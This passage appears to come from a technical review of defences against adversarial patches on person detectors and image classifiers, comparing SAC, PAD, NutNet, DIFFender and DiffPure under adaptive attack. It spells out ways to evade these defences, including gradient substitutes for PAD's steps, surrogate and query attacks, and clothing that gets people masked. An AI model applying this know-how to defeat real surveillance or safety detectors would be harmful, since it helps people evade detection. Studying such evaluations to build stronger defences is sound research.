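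One difference is that SAC's segmenter learned from patches that resemble coloured noise, while the benchmark's patches are universal and its standard objective rewards smoothness. Other tests suggest that the segmenter almost never detects some patterns. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often SAC masked at least half of a patch. SAC did so for every noise-like patch from the DPatch attack, for 34% to 38% of printable patches, and for less than 1.5% of the patches in five of six natural-looking designs. An attacker who optimises a smooth patch therefore starts with a kind of patch that the segmenter detects poorly.

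SAC is also weaker against faint patches. Liu and colleagues found that it still helped, but protected less, as they tightened the limit on how far the attacker could change each pixel. *IAP* (2025), an attack on image classifiers that makes patches hard to see, succeeded on 100% of images against SAC, while the best of the other patch attacks tested reached 11.6%. IAP generated its patches using the classifier alone, without SAC's gradients. This result concerns classifiers and digital images, and very faint changes may be hard to print.

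The number of patches also differed. Zheng and colleagues put a patch on every labelled person, so many images contain more than one patch, although shape completion assumes there is only one.

The failure also casts doubt on the original test. Image-specific attacks are at least as strong as universal ones, so if a universal patch evades SAC, the 200-step attack should have found something at least as good under comparable conditions. It may have failed because its gradient was unhelpful. While SAC masks the patch, the patch can affect the detector only by changing the mask, and the STE estimates the effect of revealing more of the current patch. But a patch that has been masked since the first step has never been optimised against the detector, so revealing it may not help the attack. Starting from a patch that already fools the detector, or adding the segmenter's output to the loss, would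 give the attacker a more useful gradient.

### Adyolo and NAPGuard

Adyolo and NAPGuard are easier to attack because they find patches the way an object detector finds people, by returning boxes with confidence scores that are differentiable functions of the pixels. Adyolo adds a "patch" class to YOLOv2, and its training alternated between optimising patches and retraining the model. NAPGuard is a separate detector trained to find patches, especially natural-looking ones.

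The benchmark's attack, which affected both defences, adds these scores to the loss, so the attacker lowers the confidences for "person" and "patch" at the same time. The attack succeeds once both are below their thresholds, and gradients never have to pass through the thresholds.

### Unfamiliar patches and retraining

SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard depend on the patches in their training data. This weakness is separate from adaptive attack, because a patch can differ from the training data without the attacker intending it. To measure the weakness, Zheng and colleagues retrained all three on the benchmark's data, leaving out two attacks on person detectors, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, which they used for testing. The table gives AP for "person".

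| Defence | AdvCloak, original | AdvCloak, retrained | AdvTshirt, original | AdvTshirt, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 | 71.29 | 34.27 | 64.47 |
| Adyolo | 18.29 | 22.36 | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | 73.16 | 50.21 | 70.89 |

SAC improved most, but Adyolo barely improved on AdvCloak, so more varied data doesn't help every defence equally.

Results also depend on the training data. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on GAP, an older collection with 25 types of patch, it reached 63.19 on AdvCloak and 45.06 on AdvTshirt, both lower than with the benchmark's 94 types. Training NAPGuard on APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of printed patches, lowered AP on AdvCloak from 52.21 to 43.85.

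The retrained segmenter is still a differentiable network, so an adaptive attacker can still use its gradients. Zheng and colleagues report no adaptive attack on it. An AP of 71.29 on AdvCloak shows that SAC can now find an unfamiliar patch, but not that it can find one optimised to evade SAC itself.

### How PAD finds a patch

PAD avoids the problem of training data by looking for two traits that Jing and colleagues attribute to all patches: content that has little to do with its surroundings, and image quality that differs from the rest of the picture because the patch was produced separately.

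PAD measures the first trait with mutual information, which expresses how much knowing one set of values reduces uncertainty about another. A window slides across the image, and PAD compares it with the windows above, below, left and right of it:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a,b) is how often pixel value a in one window goes with value b in the other. Suppose each window has four pixels, half of them black and half white. The mutual information is 1 bit if black always goes with black and white with white, and 0 if all four combinations occur equally often. Averaging the mutual information over the neighbouring windows gives one heat map.

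This measure captures pixel statistics, not meaning, and the published description leaves unclear whether low or high values indicate a patch. Jing and colleagues say that a patch shares little information with its surroundings, but their formulas use mutual information itself as the heat and later keep the highest values. Either the text omits an inversion, or patches score high in practice. If low values are suspicious, a blank wall would look like a perfect patch, because its entropy is zero and mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either window. If high values are suspicious, busy textures may be mistaken for patches, partly because estimates from small windows tend to be too high when pixels take many different values. *PatchBlock* (2026), a later defence for small devices, makes the weaker claim that the mutual information of patches deviates from that of clean regions.

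To compare image quality across the picture, PAD recompresses it as a JPEG and measures how much each pixel changes. JPEG compression converts blocks of pixels into frequency coefficients and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. If the step is 10, a coefficient of 47 becomes 50. In a region saved earlier with the same step, the coefficients are already multiples of 10, so the region hardly changes, while a patch pasted in afterwards changes more. PAD tries several compression settings because it does not know the original one.

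The remaining steps turn the two heat maps into a mask.

1. PAD rescales both maps to the range 0 to 255 and averages them with equal weight.
2. It sets the coolest 80% of the combined map to zero. The hottest fifth of every image therefore remains, whether or not there is a patch.
3. It removes small isolated spots and fills small holes by shrinking and expanding the hot areas.
4. SAM outlines all the regions it can find in the image.
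5. PAD calculates the share of each outlined region that is hot. If the share exceeds 0.5, it fills the whole region with black.

On digitally pasted patches, recompression alone works almost as well as the full PAD defence. In a test by Jing and colleagues with five patches on the YOLOv8n detector, mAP averaged 84.4 with the full defence, 84.0 with recompression alone and 78.6 with mutual information alone. They expect recompression to contribute less relative to mutual information when patches are printed, since the camera captures and compresses the patch and the scene together. The benchmark's main comparison used digitally pasted patches, so PAD may have benefited from a cue that printed patches lack.

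### Which of PAD's steps block gradients

SAM is a neural network whose mask probabilities are differentiable functions of the pixels, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as having "non-traceable gradients". Several operations around SAM do interrupt the gradient, but an attacker has a plausible substitute for each.

| Step | Effect on the gradient | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Counting pixel values for mutual information | A small change usually leaves the counts as they are, so the derivative is zero | Bins with soft edges, so that each pixel counts partly towards neighbouring values |
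| Recompression | Rounding has a derivative of zero, but the change in a pixel still has a useful derivative | None needed |
| Keeping the hottest fifth | A pixel counts as either hot or not | A smooth curve around the threshold |
| Removing spots and filling holes | Minima and maxima pass the gradient to a few pixels only | Leaving the step out while optimising |
| Choosing SAM's final outlines | Discarding weak and duplicate outlines is a discrete choice | The patch's true border, which the attacker knows |
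| Comparing the hot share with 0.5 | The derivative is zero | A penalty on any share above 0.5 |

Recompression shows how a standard attack could fail for the wrong reason. PAD's score for a coefficient c is the squared change (c − J(c))², where J is the compression. Its derivative is

$$2\,(c - J(c))\,(1 - J'(c))$$

For c = 47 and J(c) = 50, the true derivative of the rounding, J′, is zero, so the expression equals −6. The attacker can therefore lower the score by raising the coefficient towards 50. Attackers who use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against compression usually treat the compression as the identity function, as Liu and colleagues did when they attacked JPEG defences. That sets J′ to 1, which makes the expression zero. An evaluator who copied this method could wrongly conclude that PAD has no usable gradient, because the identity approximation removes it.

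SAM is the most complex component, but an attacker could leave it out of the optimisation by assuming that it outlines the patch perfectly. The patch then survives if no more than half of it is hot, which depends only on the two heat maps and the threshold. The attacker would still run the complete defence occasionally, because SAM might outline a smaller, hotter region inside the patch.

### How the benchmark attacked PAD

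The benchmark requires the patch to match its surroundings, which targets PAD's two traits as Jing and colleagues describe them, but not the quantities PAD calculates. A patch that looks natural on a jacket can still have unusual pixel statistics, or change more than the jacket does when PAD compresses the image.

If the patch was universal, like most of those in the benchmark, blending in would also have been almost impossible, because the same patch would have to match a red coat in one photograph and a striped shirt in the next. An image-specific attack could match each background separately, so it would better test whether a patch can blend in and still hide someone.

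### Is PAD hard to evade, or has nobody tried hard enough?

Jing and colleagues report no adaptive attack on PAD in their main paper. The claim that PAD resists adaptive attacks therefore rests on the benchmark's single adaptive attack, which did not use the defence's gradients.

Some evidence suggests that PAD is harder to evade than SAC. PAD masked at least half of the patch for 67% to 81% of the patches in five of the six natural-looking designs, most of which SAC missed almost completely. PAD used the same settings for every patch, so these results did not depend on tuning.

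PAD found the sixth design, which Jing and colleagues call P1, only 31% of the time. On the YOLOv5s detector, P1 lowered mAP from 95.72 to 35.96, and PAD raised it only to 42.01. Nobody designed P1 to evade PAD, yet it fools the detector and PAD usually misses it. An adaptive attacker could start from such a patch.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports similar evidence from driving scenes, using patches that were not designed against PAD. On one driving dataset, the attack success rate rose from 38.37% without PAD to 50.68% with it. On a second, it rose from 43.12% to 48.40%, and on two others it fell by only a few points. PAD's cleaning step may be part of the reason. According to Jing and colleagues' supplement to PAD, the size of the spots this step removes grows with the image. In a frame 720 pixels high, the first pass would remove hot areas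 narrower than about 18 pixels, and a patch on a distant pedestrian can easily be that small.

These results do not show how far a strong adaptive attack would lower PAD's score, but they weaken the complexity explanation, because the patches succeeded even though they were not designed to fool SAM. To separate the two possibilities, an evaluator could add the heat inside the patch to the attacker's loss, using the substitutes in the table above, and then test the finished patch on the real defence. If many such attacks, with different weights and starting points, produced only patches that PAD finds or that no longer hide anyone, we would have good reason to believe that evasion is hard.

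### Attacking PAD through a surrogate or by queries

Instead of writing a substitute for each step of PAD, an attacker could train one network to imitate it. The attacker would run PAD on many images with and without patches, record the masks, and train a U-Net to predict them. At 30 seconds per image, 10,000 examples would take about 83 hours on one machine, but the attacker would only have to do this once and could split the work among several machines. The attacker would then optimise the patch against the imitation, which runs faster than PAD. The main risk is that the patch exploits errors in the imitation, so the attacker would have to test the patch regularly against PAD and add the failures to the training data.

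Query-based attacks don't need a model of the defence. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) introduced PatchBandit, which uses only the boxes and confidence scores that a detector returns. It works on one image at a time and repeats the following steps.

1. It chooses a position for the patch on a grid, favouring positions whose features, such as closeness to an object, have worked well so far.
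2. It tries several random changes to the patch and records how much each lowers the confidence in the image's most confidently detected class.
3. It moves the patch towards the changes that worked best. This weighted average serves as an estimate of the gradient.
4. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below. Without access to the detector's gradients, PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch on YOLOv5 covered 8.3% of the image.

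The number of queries is less certain because the reported figures conflict. For YOLOv5, the median is 1,079 in the main results but 49 in another table and in the text. For Faster R-CNN, the two figures are 177 and 8. Both pairs differ by a factor of about 22, so the smaller numbers may count optimisation steps that each use about 22 queries. MohajerAnsari and colleagues claim that their attack needs over 1,000 times fewer queries than an earlier attack that used about 110,000, but at 1,079 queries it needs about 100 times fewer.

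PatchBandit's success rates were measured without any defence, so they don't directly show how well it would work against PAD. With PAD in front of the detector, 1,079 queries at 30 seconds each would take about nine hours for a single image. A universal patch would need far more queries, since the attacker has to measure each change on many images. The search would also stall whenever PAD masked the whole patch, though starting from a patch such as P1 would reduce this problem. PAD has no deliberately random component, so the attacker would not have to repeat queries to average out noise.

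### What PAD costs the defender

PAD takes 30 seconds per image, during which a camera recording 25 frames per second captures 750 frames. Some of this delay may come from the implementation, since Jing and colleagues released their code without parallel acceleration. A faster PAD would be more useful, but attacking it would also take less computation. *PatchBlock* uses a local approximation of mutual information that takes less computation and can run in real time, although it acknowledges that adaptive attackers may reduce its robustness.

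PAD also removes things that are not patches. Zheng and colleagues found that it lowered YOLOv7's AP on clean images from 95.58 to 90.58, although the average loss across all eleven detectors was 1.3 points.

In the benchmark's tests with printed patches, PAD also masked people. For someone trying to avoid detection, this works as well as being missed by the detector. PAD blacks out a whole region once more than half of it is hot, so an attacker could wear clothing that makes SAM's outline of the person count as a patch, and would not need to fool the detector. The benchmark did not test this strategy, because its attack on PAD tried to make the patch blend in.

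## Finding the patch with a generative model: NutNet and DIFFender

NutNet and DIFFender use a model of ordinary images and treat whatever the model handles badly as a patch. NutNet is deterministic, whereas DIFFender adds fresh random noise on every run. The benchmark's argument that randomness helps against adaptive attacks depends on comparing the two.

### How NutNet finds a patch

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, built NutNet around an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should rebuild clean content well and patches badly.

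A patch usually covers so little of an image that it barely affects how well the whole image is rebuilt. NutNet therefore cuts a 416 by 416 pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and rebuilds each one separately. Lin and colleagues chose the block size after surveying earlier attacks, in which effective patches were at least about a thirtieth of the image's height.

An autoencoder trained only on clean images also tends to copy any input, including patches. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues pasted random noise of various shapes into the training images. They penalised the network unless its output for these images was noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This method, which they call destructive training, requires no adversarial patches.

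The resulting network has about 5,000 parameters, compared with over a million in SAC's segmenter. Lin and colleagues argue that a small network gives an adaptive attacker less to exploit. The benchmark paper gives the opposite explanation for PAD, crediting the complexity of the Segment Anything Model.

NutNet masks a pixel only if two errors are both too large:

$$m = m_1 \odot m_2$$

The coarse mask m₁ is 1 throughout any block whose average rebuilding error exceeds a threshold κ₁, and the fine mask m₂ is 1 at any pixel whose own error exceeds κ₂. Suppose κ₁ is 0.10 and κ₂ is 0.20. In a block of patterned cloth, 10 of the 169 pixels have an error of 0.50 and the rest 0.03. The average is about 0.06, so NutNet leaves the whole block alone. In a block from the patch, 120 pixels have an error of 0.40 and the rest 0.05. The average is about 0.30, so NutNet turns the 120 pixels grey.

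Averaged over six detectors, NutNet raised AP under hiding attacks from 49.3 to 72.6 and lowered AP for false objects under appearing attacks from 80.1 to 2.0. A patch of standard size cut YOLOv2's AP from 84.7 to 32.7, and NutNet restored it to 76.2. Lin and colleagues also tested a plain grey square of the same size as a control, and AP was 79.8. NutNet therefore removed most of the patch's adversarial effect, and much of the remaining loss came from covering part of the person.

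### NutNet's adaptive test

Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the autoencoder completely and adds its rebuilding error to the loss:

$$\min_p\; L_{\text{det}}(A(p,x)) + \alpha\,\text{Dist}\big(E(A(p,x)),\,A(p,x)\big)$$

Here p is the patch, A pastes it into the image x, E is the autoencoder and α is a weight. The table shows AP for "person" on the INRIA dataset, without and with NutNet.

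| Patch | YOLOv2, without / with | YOLOv3, without / with | YOLOv4, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.0 / 78.0 | 20.6 / 83.7 | 41.7 / 82.9 |
| Adaptive, α above 1 | 78.0 / 79.6 | 63.0 / 80.5 | 66.0 / 84.9 |
| Adaptive, α below 1 | 52.0 / 78.6 | 42.9 / 76.9 | 45.6 / 85.2 |

With a large α, more of the patch got past NutNet, but the patch no longer hid people well. On YOLOv2 it did about as much damage as a grey square. With a small α, the patch still fooled the undefended detectors to some extent, but NutNet caught it.

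The largest loss in the table is 6.8 points, on YOLOv3. On YOLOv2 and YOLOv4, AP with NutNet was higher under both adaptive patches than under the ordinary one. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary patch, so on these two detectors the adaptive attack produced patches weaker than one already available.

The attack also leaves out NutNet's mask. The detector loss is computed with the whole patch visible, so it gives the attacker no information about which pixels would survive masking. Lin and colleagues explain that the attacker cannot optimise through the mask because generating it is not differentiable. The straight-through estimator (STE) is designed for non-differentiable steps like this, and Liu and colleagues had already used one to attack SAC's thresholds.

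The added term also makes the loss inconsistent in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues, because it penalises rebuilding error even in blocks that NutNet would already leave unchanged. Penalising only the part of each block's average error above κ₁ would fix this. A finer search over α could also help, since the published results distinguish only values above and below 1.

Even with a better attack, a universal patch might be hard to produce. A printed patch aligns differently with NutNet's grid in each frame, and there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible alignments even if its size and angle stay the same. The patch would need a low reconstruction error in nearly all of them, whereas a digital patch made for a single image has to work for only one.

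Lin and colleagues also attacked SAC with a similar loss on YOLOv3. SAC's AP fell from 45.6 against the ordinary patch to 43.7, while NutNet's fell by nearly 7 points to 76.9. They conclude that conventional segmentation models resist adaptive attacks poorly, but SAC was already far behind NutNet before the attacker adapted.

### Why opposing gradients do not rule out a successful patch

To explain why the attack failed, Lin and colleagues recorded two gradients during optimisation, one for fooling the detector and one for evading NutNet. They scaved both to length 1 and took their inner product, which stayed negative, so the angle between the gradients was always more than 90 degrees. A small step along one gradient alone therefore makes the other loss worse. Lin and colleagues infer that a patch can hardly achieve both goals at once.

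However, minimising a weighted sum of two competing losses produces opposing gradients anyway. At an unconstrained minimum of the sum, the total gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{det}} = -\alpha\,\nabla \text{Dist}$$

The gradients then point in opposite directions, and their inner product is −1. This happens whenever the two losses have different minima, even if some patch makes both losses low enough to meet the attacker's requirements.

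An attacker can still reduce both losses when their gradients oppose each other, unless the gradients are exactly opposite. For example, suppose the gradients are scaled to unit length and their inner product is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. If the attacker steps against their sum, each loss falls at half the rate that its own gradient would give. To show a real conflict, an evaluator could find the most damaging patch at several fixed levels of rebuilding error and test whether any patch below NutNet's threshold still hides people.

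### How DIFFender finds and repaints a patch

In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) first tried to remove patches by adding noise to the whole image and letting a diffusion model clean it up. With little noise, the patch remained, and with a lot of noise, the rest of the image lost its structure. At a noise ratio of about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the model preserved most of the image but could hardly denoise the patch. Two denoised versions of the same image differed most inside the patch, and the researchers used this difference to locate it.

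DIFFender uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that a text prompt can steer, and works as follows.

1. It adds random noise to the image at a ratio of 0.5.
2. The diffusion model predicts the clean image in a single step, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
3. DIFFender computes the difference between the two predictions, repeats the procedure until it has three differences, and averages them.
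4. It applies a threshold to the average, then smooths and slightly enlarges the resulting mask.
5. If it has found a patch, the diffusion model repaints the masked area with a second prompt, such as "clean", this time using the full sequence of denoising steps.

With xₐ as the prediction with a prompt, x_b as the prediction without one and m = 3, the initial mask is

$$\hat{M} = \text{Binarize}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |x_a^i - x_b^i|\Big)$$

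Predicting the clean image in one step gives a blurrier result but saves most of the time a diffusion model normally needs. Repainting is the slow part, so DIFFender does it only after finding a patch.

Kang and colleagues also replaced the words of each prompt with 16 adjustable vectors. They tuned these on eight images, all attacked with AdvP. The tuning penalised errors in the mask, differences between the repainted and clean images, and differences in how a classifier represents the two images internally. On the Inception-v3 classifier, tuning raised accuracy under AdvP from 77.9% with hand-written prompts to 88.3%.

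### DIFFender's adaptive test

Kang and colleagues attacked the full defence with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a straight-through estimator (STE) for the thresholds, and expectation over transformation (EOT) for the random noise. The attack on NutNet used a less complete set of tools. Each attack ran for 100 iterations on a fixed set of 512 ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifiers labelled correctly. AdvP and a second attack, LaVAN, placed patches at random positions, each covering 5% of the image. The table shows the percentage of images that two classifiers still labelled correctly.

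| Defence | Inception-v3: clean | AdvP | LaVAN | Swin-S: clean | AdvP | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Jedi | 92.2 | 67.6 | 20.3 | 93.4 | 89.1 | 12.1 |
| SAC | 92.8 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 85.9 |

DIFFender has the highest accuracy in every attacked column. On Swin-S, however, it classified about 4 more of the 512 images correctly under the AdvP attack than it did when the images were clean. An attack that doesn't lower accuracy gives little information about the defence, because the attack may have failed to optimise.

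SAC has no random component, and Zheng and colleagues later found it easy to bypass, yet here it comes within 7 points of DIFFender in every column and within 2 points on Swin-S. These attacks were too weak to reveal SAC's weakness, at least on classifiers, so DIFFender's similar scores are weak evidence that it would resist a better attacker.

Kang and colleagues do not state how many random draws they averaged, or which smooth function replaced the diffusion model when they computed derivatives. Either choice could determine whether the attack works. A longer version of the study, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), repeats the scores but mentions only BPDA and the STE, not EOT.

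Wei and colleagues tuned DIFFender only on patches covering 5% of the image, and larger patches reduced its accuracy. They report that on Inception-v3 under AdvP, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 70.5% when the patch covered 10% of the image, and to 56.6% at 15%. SAC's accuracy fell further, to 34.8%.

### From classifiers to person detectors

Kang and colleagues tested DIFFender on face recognition as well as ImageNet. It raised accuracy from 56.3% to 81.1% under GDPA, which optimises a patch's position and content, and from 42.8% to 60.7% under RHDE, which searches for the best place to put a realistic sticker. Wei and colleagues classify both attacks as non-adaptive in their ImageNet tests.

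They also extended DIFFender to person detectors that use infrared images, adding another learned token to the prompts, trained on ten infrared photographs, and two more terms to the tuning loss. On 128 test images, this version lowered the attack success rate on YOLOv3 from 84.4% to 14.8% for one infrared patch attack and from 89.1% to 10.2% for another. Neither attack took the defence into account. On images without a patch, the extended version made the detector miss the person in 7.0% of cases, compared with 42.2% for the unmodified DIFFender, so a version tuned for one kind of image can badly impair detection on another.

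To attack DIFFender on ordinary person detectors, Zheng and colleagues had to adapt a test designed for classifiers, and they ran it on code they had partly rebuilt. Their version of DIFFender located patches poorly even before the attacker adapted. They scored how well each defence's masks overlapped the true patches, with 100 being a perfect match. Across five representative attacks, DIFFender scored between 7.7 and 13.8, and NutNet between 13.0 and 43.8. On clean images, DIFFender lowered the AP of one detector, DDETR, from 92.23 to 76.31.

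*DisPatch*, a 2025 defence designed for object detectors, uses a diffusion model to regenerate the whole image. An adaptive attacker must therefore account for random changes across the whole image, whereas DIFFender repaints only the masked area.

### How randomness slows the attacker

DIFFender's noise changes both the mask and the repainted content, and with them the derivative for each patch pixel. If σ is the noise in the derivative from one draw and g is the true derivative, an average over n draws contains as much noise as signal when

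$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = |g|, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{g}\Big)^2$$

Suppose the noise is ten times as large as the signal. The attacker must then average 100 draws per step to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, so an attack of 100 steps needs 10,000 passes through the defence. If each pass takes 12 seconds, the forward passes alone take about 33 hours for one image. For 512 images, they would take nearly two years on one machine, or about two months at one second per pass. Evaluators therefore have a strong incentive to use fewer draws.

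An attack reported as "100 iterations with EOT" could use one draw per step or 100. If the noise is normally distributed and the attacker uses only the sign of each derivative, one draw per step gives the right sign about 54% of the time. After 100 steps, a pixel has moved on average only 8 steps in the right direction, with a typical random variation of 10 steps. With 100 draws per step, the sign is right about 84% of the time, and the pixel moves about 68 steps in the right direction.

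The attacker doesn't have to do all the averaging before each step. In the same example, the attacker could take 10,000 steps, each a tenth as long as before and based on one draw. If the true derivative stays constant, these steps would move the pixel about 80 of the original step lengths in the right direction, because errors in opposite directions cancel over many small steps. This still takes 10,000 passes, so it doesn't reduce the computation, but an evaluator who stops after 100 steps loses the benefit.

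Training a universal patch also averages out noise, because each step already uses several images. With 16 images and a fresh draw for each, the random part of the derivative shrinks by a factor of four. Over 1,000 steps, the attacker uses 16,000 draws without adding any specifically for the defence. Differences between the images also add noise, but they would do so against a deterministic defence too.

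DIFFender also removes some of the randomness by averaging when it computes the mask, though not when it repaints. Averaging three independent differences divides their noise by about 1.7. Both predictions in each pair start from the same noisy image, so some of the noise probably also cancels when DIFFender subtracts one from the other. Less noise makes the mask more reliable for the defender but also easier for the attacker to predict.

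Randomness would still provide some protection even if the attacker had unlimited computing time. Suppose a random filter flags scores above 0.50, and a patch's score averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. The patch evades the filter in about 69% of runs. To evade it in 95%, the attacker has to lower the average score to about 0.34, which further restricts the choice of patches. A system that checks ten frames independently would have about a 97% chance of catching the original patch at least once. Averaging three scores helps the attacker here, because it reduces the standard deviation to about 0.06 and the patch then evades the filter in about 81% of runs.

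### Does the comparison isolate randomness?

The two defences differ in many ways besides randomness, and so did the attacks on them.

| | NutNet | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Autoencoder with about 5,000 parameters | Stable Diffusion, pretrained on a large image collection |
| Sign of a patch | High rebuilding error in a block and a pixel | Large difference between two denoised images |
| Replacement for the patch | Grey | Repainted content |
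| Code in the benchmark | The published source code | Partly rebuilt |
| Mean AP before adaptation | 76.53 | 56.23 |
| Original adaptive attack | Rebuilding error added to the loss, no gradient through the mask | BPDA, STE and EOT through the defence |

The attack on DIFFender was nominally more complete, but this does not necessarily strengthen the case for randomness. An attack through a long, random pipeline needs far more computation to be equally effective, and neither study shows that its attack had stopped improving.

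Kang and colleagues compared DIFFender with a version that blanked the patch instead of repainting it. The comparison partly tests their claim that the randomness of repainting helps to preserve accuracy under adaptive attack. On Inception-v3, repainting raised accuracy by 4.3 and 5.1 points under the two adaptive attacks, but also by 5.1 points on clean images and by 5.5 points under each of the two non-adaptive attacks. On Swin-S, too, neither gain under adaptive attack exceeded the gain on clean images. If randomness in the repainting had hindered the adaptive attacker, repainting should have helped most under adaptive attack. The simpler explanation is that repainting restores content that blanking removes. Both versions used randomness to locate the patch, so the experiment can't rule out that randomness helps at that step.

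Randomising NutNet would be a cleaner test of whether randomness explains DIFFender's apparent advantage. Each time NutNet processes an image, an evaluator could shift its grid of blocks by a random 0 to 12 pixels horizontally and vertically, keeping the model, thresholds and grey filling the same. There would be 169 possible grids, so an attacker could average over all of them exactly. At NutNet's speed of about 0.07 seconds per image, that would take roughly 12 seconds per step, or 20 minutes for 100 steps. If the shifted version resisted attack no better than the original, DIFFender's apparent advantage would more likely come from its slowness or from how little protection it provided to begin with.

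## How randomised defences fared against stronger attacks

The attacks on DIFFender may have been too weak to show whether randomness protects it. Several research groups have attacked other randomised defences, and their methods have improved over time. Most of these defences protect image classifiers against small changes to the whole image, so the results apply to patch defences only by analogy.

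### DiffPure and its first evaluation

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which runs every image through a diffusion model before a classifier labels it. The attacker in this setting may change every pixel, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. DiffPure first mixes the image with noise:

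$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

Here xₐ is the attacked image and ε is random noise. The factor α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t* increases. If α is 0.9, a change of 0.03 to a pixel shrinks to 0.028, and the added noise, with a standard deviation of 0.32, largely hides it. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise along the way.

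Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. Too much noise also destroys the content of the image, so t*, which sets the amount of noise, has to be a compromise. The method works best against small changes, and Kang and colleagues abandoned it for patches before settling on DIFFender's design.

An evaluator attacking DiffPure needs the derivative of the whole denoising process. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than most hardware has. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and uses the same amount of memory however many steps there are. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), they ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and reported a robust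 accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, which is the share of test images the classifier still labelled correctly under attack.

### Better gradients lowered the score

The adjoint method gives the exact gradient in theory, but its accuracy depends on the software that solves the equations. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced this method with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They combined the surrogate's gradients with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and keeps each pixel within the allowed change, and with expectation over transformation (EOT). DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

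AutoAttack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.60%, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) was weaker still, leaving it at 81.45%. Kang and colleagues used BPDA against DIFFender, so they may have overestimated its robustness in the same way. The comparison isn't exact, because DIFFender repaints only the masked area.

Later evaluations with exact gradients gave similar results. *ADBM* (2024) used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others. With many random draws per step in the evaluation, DiffPure with 100 denoising steps had a robust accuracy of 45.83%. A second version, using a sampler that normally adds no fresh noise while denoising, scored 41.21%. With ten steps, both versions scored 41.02%. The first stage of DiffPure was random in both versions, but the extra randomness during denoising added at most about 5 points.

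In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier attempts to compute exact gradients. Some attacks averaged too few random draws. Others rounded the diffusion times differently in the forward and backward passes, so they computed the gradient of a slightly different process. After correcting these errors, Kassis and colleagues lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% in only ten attack steps, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation that judged attacks in the same way.

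A more serious error affected MimicDiffusion, a defence that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The attacker's gradient has to pass through this guidance, which requires second derivatives that standard software switches off by default. The original evaluation therefore lacked a meaningful gradient and reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. With the correct gradient, Kassis and colleagues reduced this to 2.73%, counting an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier on any of 128 random runs. That criterion is harsh, because an image that fails in 5% of runs will almost certainly fail at least once in 128. But accuracy was still only 25.78% under a majority vote over the runs, so most of the drop came from correcting the gradient.

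### One run, ten runs or a vote

The same attack on a randomised defence can look weak or strong depending on how the evaluator counts successes. Early evaluators of DiffPure purified each finished adversarial image once. Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times and scored the results in two ways. Under the worst-case rule, the attack succeeds if any run misclassifies the image. Under the majority rule, the most common label is the classifier's answer, so the attacker has to fool it in most runs. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

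| Attack | Worst-case rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| Exact gradients | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| Exact gradients with DiffAttack's extra loss | 15.63 | 39.45 |

The worst-case figures exaggerate the weakness of a system that purifies each image once. Kassis and colleagues checked ten purified copies at every attack step and stopped at the first error, so over 100 steps an attack could have up to 1,000 chances to cause an error. Under the majority rule, which is less sensitive to luck, exact gradients still lowered accuracy by about 33 points more than BPDA did.

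*DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss at intermediate denoising steps to strengthen the attack. The table suggests this loss contributes little once the gradients are correct, since the 1.56-point difference amounts to four images.

Kassis and colleagues also proved that an attack with accurate gradients acts on the diffusion model as well as the classifier, and can steer the diffusion model into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem describes what the attack optimises but does not guarantee success, so their experiments are better evidence that the diffusion model fails to clean attacked images.
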